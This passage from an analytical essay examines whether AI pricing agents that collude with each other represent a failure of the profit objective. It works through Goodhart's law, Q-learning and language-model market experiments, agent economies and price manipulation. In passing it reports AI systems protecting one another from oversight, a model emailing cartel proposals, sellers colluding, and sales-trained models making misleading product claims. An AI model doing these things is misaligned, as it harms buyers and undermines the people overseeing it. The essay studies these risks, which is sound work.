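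The same concern applies to agents that monitor other agents. Researchers have reported models protecting each other from oversight, although some critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) suspect that the design of the experiment explains the result. Preventing agents from communicating would give up the benefits seen in the search for software flaws. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* expects that it will be difficult to get agents to cooperate while avoiding both collusion and conflict. It also warns that agents that behave safely individually often don't behave safely as a group. Each seller in Anthropic's pricing game was only doing its assigned job of maximising profit, and the harm to buyers came from what the sellers did together.

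## Is collusion a failure of the profit objective?

If a firm tells its software to maximise profit, and the software earns more by keeping prices high, then in one sense the objective has not failed, because the firm got what it asked for. In another sense it has. Society lets firms pursue profit because, in a competitive market, profit can serve as a proxy for the value a firm creates, and the extra profit from keeping prices high does not reflect extra value.

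One reading is about the objective the firm gives its software, and the other is about what society hoped to get from such instructions. A third objective is the program's own table or model of payoffs, which determines its prices. Collusion can serve one of these objectives while failing another.

### What buyers lose at the monopoly price

In the two-seller test market, we can calculate how far profit and value come apart. Buyers' surplus is the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they did pay. With logit demand, the average per potential buyer is

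buyers' surplus = 0.25 × ln[ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

Adding the sellers' profit gives total surplus, the value that trade creates regardless of who receives it.

| Price charged by both sellers | Joint profit | Buyers' surplus | Total surplus | Buyers who walk away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.000 (unit cost) | 0 | 1.176 | 1.176 | 0.9% |
| 1.473 (Nash) | 0.446 | 0.715 | 1.161 | 5.7% |
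| 1.775 (typical of Q-learners) | 0.644 | 0.445 | 1.089 | 17% |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.675 | 0.327 | 1.002 | 27% |

When the price rises from the Nash level to the monopoly level, the sellers gain 0.229 and the buyers lose 0.388. Most of the buyers' loss goes to the sellers, because the 73% who still buy pay 0.452 more each. But 0.159 of value is lost, because an extra 21% of buyers walk away, and they were willing to pay between 1.473 and 1.925 for something that costs 1 to make.

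The damage also gets worse as the sellers approach the maximum. Raising the price from the Nash level to 1.775 adds 0.198 to their profit and destroys 0.072 of value. Raising it the rest of the way adds only another 0.031 to their profit and destroys a further 0.087 of value.

The same market shows why profit can look like a good proxy. Here are three ways for a seller to earn more:

| Change | Seller's own profit | Buyers' surplus | Total surplus |
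| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It raises its product's quality from 2 to 2.1 at no extra cost, with both prices at 1.473 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| It cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66 and its rival stays at 1.925 | +0.07 | +0.13 | +0.07 |
| Both sellers raise their prices from 1.473 to 1.925 | +0.11 | −0.39 | −0.16 |

When the seller improves its product or undercuts its rival, its own gain is close to the gain for everyone. Raising prices jointly with the rival earns the seller the most, and it is the only one of these changes that destroys value. The seller can't do this alone, because raising its own price to 1.925 while the rival stayed at 1.473 would cut its profit from 0.223 to 0.118. The social case for profit-seeking therefore depends on competition to make the harmful option unprofitable, and a program that learns to sustain high prices with its rival removes that protection.

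### Wrong estimates and satisfied firms

The view that nothing failed also assumes that the program maximised profit. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call this kind of assumption the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and argue that it is false for practically every trained system. A system may be unable to represent the best policy, it may learn from unrepresentative data, or its training may stop too early. The Q-learning sellers have all three problems, because they can choose from only 15 prices, rarely visit many rows of the table, and explore less over time.

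Maier and colleagues also mention performativity, where a system changes the environment it learns from, but they leave it out of their main argument because research on it is at an early stage. Performativity is central to pricing because each seller's prices affect what its rival learns, and so what the seller will face later.

A program's errors can help or hurt the firm that uses it. In the earlier invented market, where sellers have no costs and estimate demand from their own past prices, the results were:

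| Situation | Estimates | Profit per seller | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sellers know the true demand | Right | 22.2 | 3.33 |
| The data come from prices that tended to rise and fall together | Wrong | 24.0 | 4.00 |
| The data come from prices that tended to move in opposite directions | Wrong | 20.4 | 2.86 |
| One seller fixes its price at 3.57 and the other responds accurately | Right | 22.3 and 23.0 | 3.57 and 3.39 |

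The sellers at 4.00 are wrong about demand, but their mistake makes both firms richer at the buyers' expense. At 2.86 the same kind of mistake benefits buyers. In the last row, a small case of the result in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, buyers overpay even though nobody has made a mistake. A firm can therefore profit from wrong estimates, and correct estimates don't guarantee a good outcome for society.

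It is harder to say whether the program carried out the firm's instruction. The Q-learners that settled at a price of 1.775 earned 0.322 a round, more than the Nash profit of 0.223. Yet Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the typical program could have earned 17.5% more against the same rival. The program therefore failed if "maximise profit" means earning as much as possible against the actual rival. It succeeded if the phrase means earning more than two sellers who both met that standard would, and it did so because both sellers fell short of it. A firm probably also wants to avoid legal action, which the program's profit figure doesn't take into account.

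### The four kinds of Goodhart failure

For society, then, profit is a proxy that can fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. It distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects, and calls whoever relies on the proxy the regulator. For collusion, the regulator is society, or the lawmakers who act for it.

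Regressional effects come from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, the highest scorers will be partly good and partly lucky. An investor who picked last year's most profitable firms would have this problem. Collusion hardly fits this description. The test market's demand has no randomness, and high scorers in a regressional case are still better than average, only by less than their scores suggest, whereas colluding sellers earn more while creating less value. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* suggests that regressional effects may not be what Goodhart's law is about, because no optimiser could avoid the error.

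Extremal effects occur when optimisation pushes the proxy to values at which its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Collusion only superficially resembles an extremal effect. Monopoly profit is an extreme value, but in the test market a joint price rise increases profit and reduces total surplus from the first step above cost.

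In a causal Goodhart effect, acting on a relationship changes it. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. This describes the sellers with fitted demand lines quite well, if we put the firm in the regulator's place and treat its estimated profit as the proxy for its true profit. When firms change their prices based on the line, they spoil the data used to fit it, because their rivals change prices at the same time. The causal kind fits society's problem less well, since the sellers set their profits and society didn't.

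Adversarial effects involve another party with its own goals. One version is the cobra effect, named after a story that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. In the formal version, the regulator rewards a metric, and the agent changes a cause of the metric that the regulator had treated as fixed. When the metric is profit, that cause is rivalry between sellers. Lawmakers can rely on profit as long as sellers have to take their rivals' prices as given, but sellers who compete repeatedly can influence those prices.

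This is the closest fit, but only a partial one. A cobra breeder can act alone, while a seller that raises its price alone loses money. The breeder also knows about the reward and its purpose, whereas the Q-learning programs have no concept of a regulator and the sellers with faulty demand lines weren't trying to influence anyone. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* accepts the adversarial category but calls it extremely broad compared with the others. Collusion shows how broad it is, since the category would cover both Claude Opus 4.6's emails proposing a cartel and two Q-learning programs that happened to learn a price war.

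### Does the gap between profit and value explain collusion?

Every measurable target leaves something out, so after any bad outcome someone can point to what the target missed. Neth goes further in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepting that proxies can be useful and trying to establish when maximising one does harm.

Neth starts from a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). They describe the world as a list of features, such as happiness and beauty, each with a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, and the proxy depends on only some of the features. If an optimiser maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy ignores falls to its lowest value, because any resources used for that feature could have raised the proxy instead.

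Neth shows that optimising only part of what matters need not make things worse. Let x be happiness and y beauty, let the true value be x + y, and suppose the available resources allow any combination with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. An optimiser that maximises only x brings x to about 4.25 and y to zero, for a true value of about 4.25. This is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), where the value was 6, but a gain if it started at (2, 2), where the value was 4.

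Neth therefore proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some feature that the proxy ignores is currently above its minimum, and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. When the condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually leads to a worse outcome than leaving things alone.

Whether collusion creates or destroys value also depends on the baseline. The monopoly price creates 1.002 of value per potential buyer compared with no trade, but destroys 0.159 compared with the Nash price. To argue that profit-seeking has failed, one therefore has to assume that competition was possible, which is reasonable in the test market but less obvious where only one firm would have entered.

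Whether collusion is a failure of the profit objective also depends on what profit was a proxy for. Suppose buyers' surplus is the ignored feature. The theorem implies that the optimiser would push it to zero, but the cartel leaves buyers 0.327, because sellers who charge everyone the same price would lose too many customers if they went higher. If the cartel could charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay, it would sell to everyone who values the product above cost. Buyers' surplus would fall to zero, and joint profit would reach 1.176, which is all the value the market can create and more than the 1.161 created at the Nash price. That outcome would be a complete failure for someone who cared about buyers, but not for someone who wanted profit to track total value.

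Neth acknowledges that the model leaves out strategic interaction, which is a serious omission for collusion. The programs in the pricing experiments all had profit as their target, yet their prices ranged from the Nash level to near the monopoly level, depending on their memory, patience and exploration. The gap between profit and value existed in all of those markets, so although it explains why high prices do harm, it can't explain why some programs reached them and others didn't.

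### Do better optimisers collude more?

Stronger optimisation should make the problem worse if Goodhart's law explains it, but should help if programs charge high prices because they learn badly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) makes the Goodhart prediction more precise by distinguishing a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure too far is merely useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. The paper proves that the version that applies depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. The theorem treats the gap as random, whereas here it depends on what the sellers do. The test market still resembles the strong version, because total surplus falls fastest as profit nears its maximum.

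*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) provides the main evidence for bad learning. It first analyses two Q-learning programs in a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the earlier pool game. The programs had no memory, so they couldn't punish each other. With a constant rate of exploration and unlimited time, they did not settle on cooperation. If exploration faded too quickly, they could get stuck cooperating. Once both programs estimated a higher value for cooperating, they rarely tried competing again, so those estimates went uncorrected.

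Banchio and Mantegazza's programs, by contrast, cooperated most of the time even though they picked at random in 10% of rounds throughout the experiment. Different assumptions about learning rates may explain the discrepancy.

Abada and colleagues then simulated Q-learners with one round of memory in a market where firms choose quantities. They let the rate of exploration fall to 10%, 1% or 0.1% by the end of training, and the programs cooperated less when they had explored more. In an earlier study in *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2023) reached a similar diagnosis for programs that operated batteries, and suggested that a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening while the programs learn.

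When Abada and colleagues tried three more advanced algorithms, including an actor-critic method, the type that Frick used, the apparent collusion disappeared. The actor-critic program also consistently earned more than a Q-learner when competing against it. A firm using Q-learning would therefore gain by upgrading, and if its rivals upgraded too, the market could become competitive. Abada and colleagues add that a firm that keeps overly simple software despite this incentive might be colluding through its choice of software.

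This supports the faulty-learning account, but Abada and colleagues limit the claim to their own market, and actor-critic programs elsewhere have behaved differently. Frick's actor-critic programs reached an average profit index of about 0.30 with two sellers and 0.25 with three, well below the 0.85 for two Q-learners. These low profits are consistent with *Collusion by mistake*. But the programs that had learned to punish price cuts after 50,000 rounds mostly kept doing so when training continued, and more training should have removed the punishment if it had been a simple error.

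*Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing* tested another actor-critic method and found a collusion index of 0.69 when the sellers changed their prices at the same time. When each seller changed its price at its own random times, the index fell by 48%, and a delay in seeing the other's price brought it down to 0.28. The algorithm was the same throughout, so in this market the timing of price changes had a large effect that was unrelated to the sellers' capability.

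Theory also gives a reason to doubt that better learning always restores competition. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove that under broad conditions two Q-learners arrive at the win-stay lose-shift strategy described earlier. They found the same result in experiments with deep learning algorithms.

The earlier pool game shows why two perfect optimisers might keep this strategy and go on cooperating if they are patient. When both players contribute, each gets $3.60. A player who keeps the money instead gets $3.80, but the other player then keeps the money too, and both get $2.00 in the next round before they go back to contributing. The player who deviates gains 20 cents now and loses $1.60 a round later, which is worthwhile only if their discount factor is below 0.125. Longer plans do no better, since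 a player who keeps the money in every round alternates between $3.80 and $2.00.

Stronger optimisation should therefore eliminate high prices that depend on mistakes, but not necessarily those that depend on effective punishment. It can also raise prices by itself. In the invented market, the seller that fixes its price at 3.57 raises both prices because it anticipates how an accurate rival will respond.

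The language-model results tend to suggest that more capable systems collude more. Most small open models earned less than the Nash profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to the monopoly profit, although GPT-5.5 with reasoning traded near the Nash level in the Kyle market. These models differ in much besides capability, so a cleaner test would use a single learning method and vary only how long it trains. At each stage, researchers could calculate how much a seller would gain by switching to the best possible plan against its rival, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did. If prices fell as that gain shrank, the high prices had depended on mistakes. If the gain fell to zero and prices stayed high, better learning would have made the collusion more stable.

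## Could prices or profit be safe targets for advanced AI?

If better learning can make collusion more stable, profit is a risky target for a very capable system. But prices still let people make sensible decisions while knowing little about the rest of the economy, which is what Hayek valued in them. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have hoped to get the same benefit inside computers by having programs trade in place of people.

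### Programs that pay for what they use

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, proposed agoric systems, named after the agora, the marketplace of a Greek city. In these systems, the owner of a machine charges programs for processor time and storage. Each program passes its costs on to the program it serves, perhaps with a royalty added, and the person at the end of the chain pays the total. Miller and Drexler argued that computers were becoming too complex for an operating system to allocate resources by fixed rules, because knowledge of which tasks matter most is spread among thousands of programmers. They expected programs to form something like firms and trade only in larger units, because the accounting for very small tasks would cost more than it saved.

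A program in such a system can follow the simple rule of making something only if it sells for more than its inputs cost. The rule increases value as long as prices reflect costs. Suppose a sorting service costs 1 to run, and another program could use it to produce an answer worth 1.60 to a user. At the Nash price from the two-seller market, 1.473, the program buys the service and the user gets the answer. But if two sorting services have learned to charge an inflated price of 1.775, the program correctly follows its rule and declines, and the system loses 0.60 of value.

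Miller and Drexler point out that software markets have an advantage over human ones, because a law can only penalise violations, whereas a computer system can make some of them impossible, for example by never letting one program tamper with another's contents. This works for theft but doesn't help much with collusion, because charging a collusive price such as 1.775 is an ordinary operation rather than a forbidden one that the system can block.

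### A program made of competing bidders

In the 1990s, Eric Baum built Hayek, a learning program run as an internal market of small programs, each with its own money. Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, claimed three benefits for the internal prices. A small program's price comes to estimate the future reward from using it, the program with the highest estimate acts next, and a new program can enter only if its expected reward is higher than that of its direct competitors.

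*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a version in which the parts are programs that bid for control of a puzzle. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, makes its moves, and then collects any reward plus the next winner's bid. Suppose solving the puzzle pays 10. One program buys control for 4, makes some useful moves and sells control for 7 to another, which finishes the puzzle and collects the 10. Each earns 3. A program that bought control for 7 and made bad moves might get only 5 from the next bidder and lose 2. Programs that prosper create altered copies of themselves, and those that lose their starting money disappear. The system learned to solve almost all random block-stacking problems with target stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods could handle stacks of at most 8 blocks.

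Baum and Durdanovic credit this success to three rules: some program owns everything, all trades are voluntary, and trades neither create nor destroy money. Under these rules, a newcomer can make money only by increasing the total reward that the system earns from outside. They also ran the system with the rules broken:

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Programs could create money in various ways | They exploited the loophole and left the hard problems unsolved |
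| Money drained out of the system too fast | The economy collapsed to almost random programs |
| The system drew the auction winner at random, with better odds for higher bids | It never solved a problem with more than six blocks |

The last change violates property rights, because an owner can no longer keep the puzzle by outbidding everyone else. Earlier systems had a related flaw, since they usually split the reward among all programs active when it arrived. If two useful programs would earn 5 each from a reward of 10, a third that merely switches itself on at the right moment takes 3.33 and leaves them with 3.33 each.

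Each of these failures comes from a gap between what an agent earns and what it contributes, and programs found the gaps without intending to cheat. The three rules leave another gap because they don't prevent bidders from keeping their bids low together. Suppose several programs could finish the puzzle, but none bids more than 3. The program that made the opening moves had paid 4, so it loses 1 every time and eventually goes broke, even if the others can't finish the puzzle without it.

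Collusion is unlikely in the block-stacking system. Newcomers start with as much money as the largest reward earned so far, so they can afford to outbid a colluding group. The programs also sense only the blocks, so they can't watch a rival's bids and retaliate, though agents with a record of past auctions could.

Internal prices divide up a reward that comes from outside the system, so they also don't determine the system's overall goal. If the owner uses a company's profit as that reward, the system's parts will cooperate to raise profit, and a well-run internal market might then make the system better at colluding with the company's competitors.

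### Markets for agents that act for people

The most developed recent proposal, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), concerns trade between separate agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect AI agents to form an economy that runs too fast for people to supervise each deal, so they want to design its markets in advance. In one of their examples, two AI assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way and receives a payment in a virtual currency, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more.

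They suggest giving every user the same amount of the currency to keep such a system fair. The assistants would bid for shared resources such as computing power, data and priority in a queue. A successful auction would pass what the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called the envy test, meaning no user would prefer someone else's resources and leftover currency to their own.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't guarantee equal results, because a more capable assistant may bid more cleverly. They cite early studies in which stronger assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They also warn of a repeat of the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that researchers attribute to automated trading. As a remedy, they propose partly insulating the assistants' market from the wider economy, with a separate currency and controls on exchanging it for ordinary money.

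Insulation limits the effects of a bad price but doesn't correct the price. If many assistants learn to bid low together, their users get cheap computing power, and the operator may conclude that it has plenty to spare. The proposal still depends on the bids reflecting what users want.

### What prices leave out

Even an undistorted price reflects only what people pay for. Much of what they value most, such as the company of friends, is hard to buy without spoiling it. A volunteer who maintains free software may create more value than a well-paid advertiser, but an optimiser that scores work only by revenue would rank the advertiser's work higher.

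Profit leaves out more than prices do, because it counts one side's gains as the other side's costs. Suppose a company can choose between two plans:

| Plan | Profit | Staff's gain from working there | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 15 |

A profit maximiser picks plan A. Competition for workers may push the company towards plan B, but again only if the company can't set wages as it likes.

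Treating money as the final goal also makes it hard to explain why people trade. A payment moves money from one person to another, so if money were all that mattered, one side's gain would always equal the other's loss. Trade benefits both sides because they want different things that money can buy.

People may also pay for things that are bad for them. The essay *A market is a neural network* compares a market to a training process that tries one product after another and produces more of whatever sells. This process has delivered food and clothing, but also tobacco and endlessly scrolling feeds, and the essay argues that it will eventually find whatever people are least able to stop buying. As a commenter objects, markets don't learn the way neural networks do. But the argument doesn't need that analogy, because any effective search for sales will find compulsive products if they exist,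 and a more capable optimiser would find them sooner.

### Training a model to sell

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how training for market success affects a language model's honesty. They gave two small open models descriptions of electronic products from Amazon and asked for sales pitches. Twenty customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini each chose between two pitches for the same product. The researchers trained each model on the winning pitches, and in a variant also trained it to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then checked new pitches for claims that misrepresented the product.

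| Model and training | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

In one case, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material and the instructions had told the models to stay truthful. Training also made the Llama model's pitches more persuasive, and people preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

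The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. These numbers come from different training methods, and the 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won, they could explain only a small part of Llama's improvement. Qwen's pitches also became more misleading, but they sold hardly any better. Deception therefore looks more like a by-product of the training than the reason for the extra sales.

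The side effect also varied between models. In a similar experiment with social media posts, disinformation from Qwen rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79% of posts, but Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53% while its posts became more popular. El and Zou's claim that competitive success consistently erodes alignment is therefore too strong. Their results still show that a target based on customers' choices gives little protection against false claims.

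The design explains why. The customers judged the pitches without the product in front of them, so they couldn't tell whether the case was silicone, and nobody returned it. Suppose a sale is worth 10 to the seller, and a false claim raises the chance of a sale from 50% to 56%. The claim then adds 0.60 to expected revenue. It becomes unprofitable only if the seller expects a penalty of more than 1.07 for each sale made with it. If a regulator catches one such sale in a hundred, the fine has to exceed 107, more than ten times the value of the sale.

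A usable target therefore has to count harm to outsiders against the optimiser. This is possible for costs that someone can measure, such as refunds. It is harder for pricing, where the harm is the buyers' lost surplus, because a regulator needs to know demand and costs to calculate it.

### An agent that gains from a higher price

The cost of harm isn't the only thing a target can get wrong, since the agent may be able to move the price itself. As an illustration, suppose a company runs an internal market on whether a project will succeed, and gives the agent in charge of the project more resources when the price is high. Let w be what the agent gains for each unit by which the price rises, and k the amount by which each unit it buys moves the price. If the price starts at the true value and the agent buys x units, the price rises by kx. The agent gains wkx, but it has paid kx too much for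 each of x units, a loss of kx². Its net gain is

wkx − kx²

which is largest when x = w/2. The agent therefore distorts the price by kw/2. With w = 10 and k = 0.1, it buys 5 units and raises the price by 0.5. It gains 5 from the higher price, loses 2.5 by overpaying and nets 2.5.

The distortion is smaller in a deeper market, where each purchase moves the price less. If k falls to 0.001, the same agent raises the price by only 0.005. But an agent with a hundred times as much at stake would bring the distortion back to 0.5. So a market deep enough for today's agents may not be deep enough for one that controls a large budget or a whole company.

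The agent has this motive only because its reward depends on the price. If it could earn money only by holding an asset until the outcome was known, raising the price would just make its own purchases more expensive. It would then trade like the informed traders in the Kyle market, who reveal only part of what they know but don't gain from pushing the price away from the asset's true value.

With more competitors, each agent would have less power over the price, but adding a few may not be enough, as the markets with five language-model sellers showed.

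### Traders who push the price back

According to a well-known argument, manipulation defeats itself. In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009), the economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea added a manipulator to a Kyle market. If the other traders know which way the manipulator tends to push the price, they allow for it, so the average push has no effect. The part they don't foresee works like noise trading and gives informed traders more to gain. More traders then pay to find out the true value, and the price can be more accurate than it would be without the manipulator.

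A simplified version of the illustration shows how the correction works. Let m other traders know the true value and sell when the price is too high, with each of them, and the agent, choosing its best trade given everyone else's. The distortion falls from kw/2 to

kw/(m + 2)

and the agent and each informed trader earn kw²/(m + 2)².

| Informed traders | Units the agent buys | Price distortion | Agent's net gain | Each informed trader's profit |
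| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 2.50 | – |
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Suppose learning the true value costs c, and traders join until they only just cover that cost. With c = 0.40, three join and the distortion is 0.20. If the agent's stake doubles to w = 20, eight join and the distortion is still 0.20. As long as it pays some traders to join, the distortion is about √(kc), which doesn't depend on the agent's stake. The strongest point in favour of Hanson and Oprea's argument is that a more determined manipulator attracts more opponents.

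But c does matter. If learning the value costs 5, even a single informed trader would lose money, so the whole distortion of 0.50 remains. An advanced AI system may know things about its own project that outsiders can't check at any reasonable cost, and then nobody can correct the distortion.

The informed traders must also act independently. If the eight traders in the last row sold as a cartel, they would behave like the single trader in the second row, raising the distortion from 0.10 to 0.33 and their joint profit from 0.80 to 1.11. The trading programs that learned to hold back their orders suggest that this could happen without an agreement.

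Finally, the argument holds only if the asset's value doesn't depend on its price. In the project example, a higher price brings more resources, which may make the project more likely to succeed. A trader who sold at the higher price could then lose money even if they were right about the project's chances before it got those resources. The problem is worse for rents and petrol prices, because a tenant who thinks rents are too high can't profit by betting against them. A new seller has to correct those prices by charging less.

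### Many copies of one model

A company might try to keep each agent too small to matter. This can fail if the agents are copies of one model. In the illustration, replace the agent whose stake is 10 with 100 agents whose stakes are 0.1 each, and leave out the informed traders:

| Behaviour | Bought by each agent | Total bought | Price distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent trades and the rest do nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
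| All 100 trade, each responding to the others | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| All 100 follow the rule that suits a lone agent | 0.05 | 5 | 0.5 |

An auditor who tested one copy would measure a distortion of 0.005 and probably approve it. But if the company deployed 100 copies with the same rule, the distortion would be 0.5, the same as with the single large agent.

Independent agents would move away from this outcome, because any one of them could nearly double its gain by not buying. It would still benefit from the higher price without overpaying. Copies that update together never discover this, because whenever one buys less, so do the others, and the price falls. The sellers whose identical software tested the same prices at the same time had a similar problem.

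Language-model agents can share instructions as well as a model. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had one language model, the optimiser, revise the instructions shared by two GPT-5.2 sellers. The sellers competed for 30 rounds in each of four markets, then the optimiser read their records and revised the instructions. This process ran three times. Tian limited the optimiser to general advice without specific prices and explicitly banned using the instructions for secret messages.

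Each seller's final instructions were to consider its price relative to the competitor's, avoid exact ties, avoid being the most expensive and stop experimenting once it had found a good range. An intermediate version also included advice to follow competitors' price increases. In four new markets with different demand, the sellers kept their stable prices, which Tian interprets as a general ability to coordinate.

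The evidence that optimisation increased collusion is weak. Total profit didn't change significantly, but the distance between each seller's profit and its monopoly profit had fallen by the third revision (p = 0.03). That distance can fall just because the sellers share the same total more evenly. If the monopoly profit is 0.337 each, sellers earning 0.40 and 0.25 are on average 0.075 away from it, while sellers earning 0.325 each are 0.012 away, although both pairs earn 0.65 in total. The final advice to be clearly cheaper than the leading seller also doesn't sound like advice for a cartel, since two sellers can't both be cheaper than each other.

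The optimiser was also searching for instructions that raised the two sellers' joint profit, which is a cartel's objective. The study is therefore closer to a vendor advising two competitors than to rivals each improving their own software. It does show that such a vendor could write advice that carries over to new markets. The Q-learning programs could coordinate only with the partner they had trained with, whereas any number of agents can receive the same page of instructions. But both sellers in the new markets had that page, so the test doesn't show how well the instructions work against a seller without them.

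The latest successor to Baum's machine, *Economy of Minds* (2026), also relies on a shared model. Its language-model agents bid for the right to act and build up wealth, as Baum's programs did, but they all run on the same model and differ only in their prompts. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, the system can coordinate agents on tasks in mathematics, finance and hardware design. But if the shared model overrates a certain kind of plan, many bidders may overrate it too, and the winning bid will look like the result of a competitive market. Different prompts may reduce this problem, but we can't expect them to remove it.

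Running different models should make shared errors less likely, although Lee's results from mixed markets suggest that the benefit depends on which models a company combines. A better check would be to test the copies together, at the scale the company plans to use, and compare the price with what it would be if each copy decided independently.

### Which targets come closest

The safest targets would leave the agent with no power over the price, face it with independent and well-informed counterparties, charge it for harm to outsiders, and prevent many copies from acting as one. Some uses of prices come much closer to this than others:

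| Target | Power over the price | Independent check | Harm to outsiders | Many copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimise the cost of computing time for a fixed task | Very little in a large market | Other buyers and competing suppliers | Pollution, unless a tax covers it | Could move the price together |
| Forecast an event and earn money when the outcome is known | None over the payoff, unless the agent can affect the event | The outcome itself | Whatever the agent does to change the outcome | Share the same mistakes |
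| Maximise a company's profit | Often considerable | Competitors, if they don't collude | Mostly missing | Can keep prices high together |

Prices could be a reasonably safe guide for an agent that buys computing time for a fixed task, which is close to what Miller and Drexler had in mind. Somebody else has already decided that the task is worth doing, so the agent only has to avoid waste. A forecasting agent also has a fairly good target as long as it can't influence the event it forecasts, but that becomes harder to guarantee as agents gain more ability to act.

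A company's profit has problems in every column, but it is also the target businesses are most likely to choose, because it is what their owners want. Competition law, refunds and taxes can narrow the gap between profit and value, as they do for human managers. But those rules rely on companies not easily finding every profitable action the rules fail to cover, and a stronger optimiser would be more likely to find them.

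### Rewarding only the current round

A developer could also shorten the period over which the agent earns its reward. The threat of a price war in the next round can't deter an agent that cares only about the current one, as the earlier experiments with impatient Q-learners and GPT-5.2 suggest.

Learning errors can persist even with a shorter horizon, because a program can misjudge its current profit. The sellers with fitted demand lines made this mistake, as did the traders that gave up on larger orders after bad luck. A developer who wants competitive prices may therefore need to correct the learning method as well as shorten the horizon.

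Manipulation also remains possible, because the agent in the internal market buys its 5 units and collects its gain within a single round. A seller that commits to a high price can also profit in one round if its rival responds before the round ends.

A short horizon can make other harms worse. A fine of more than 107 would deter the false sales claim in the earlier example only if the agent's reward included the fine. If the reward covers only today's sales and the fine arrives next year, the agent still gains 0.60 from every false claim. The same goes for refunds, lost customers and damage to the company's reputation, which currently give a seller some reason to be honest.
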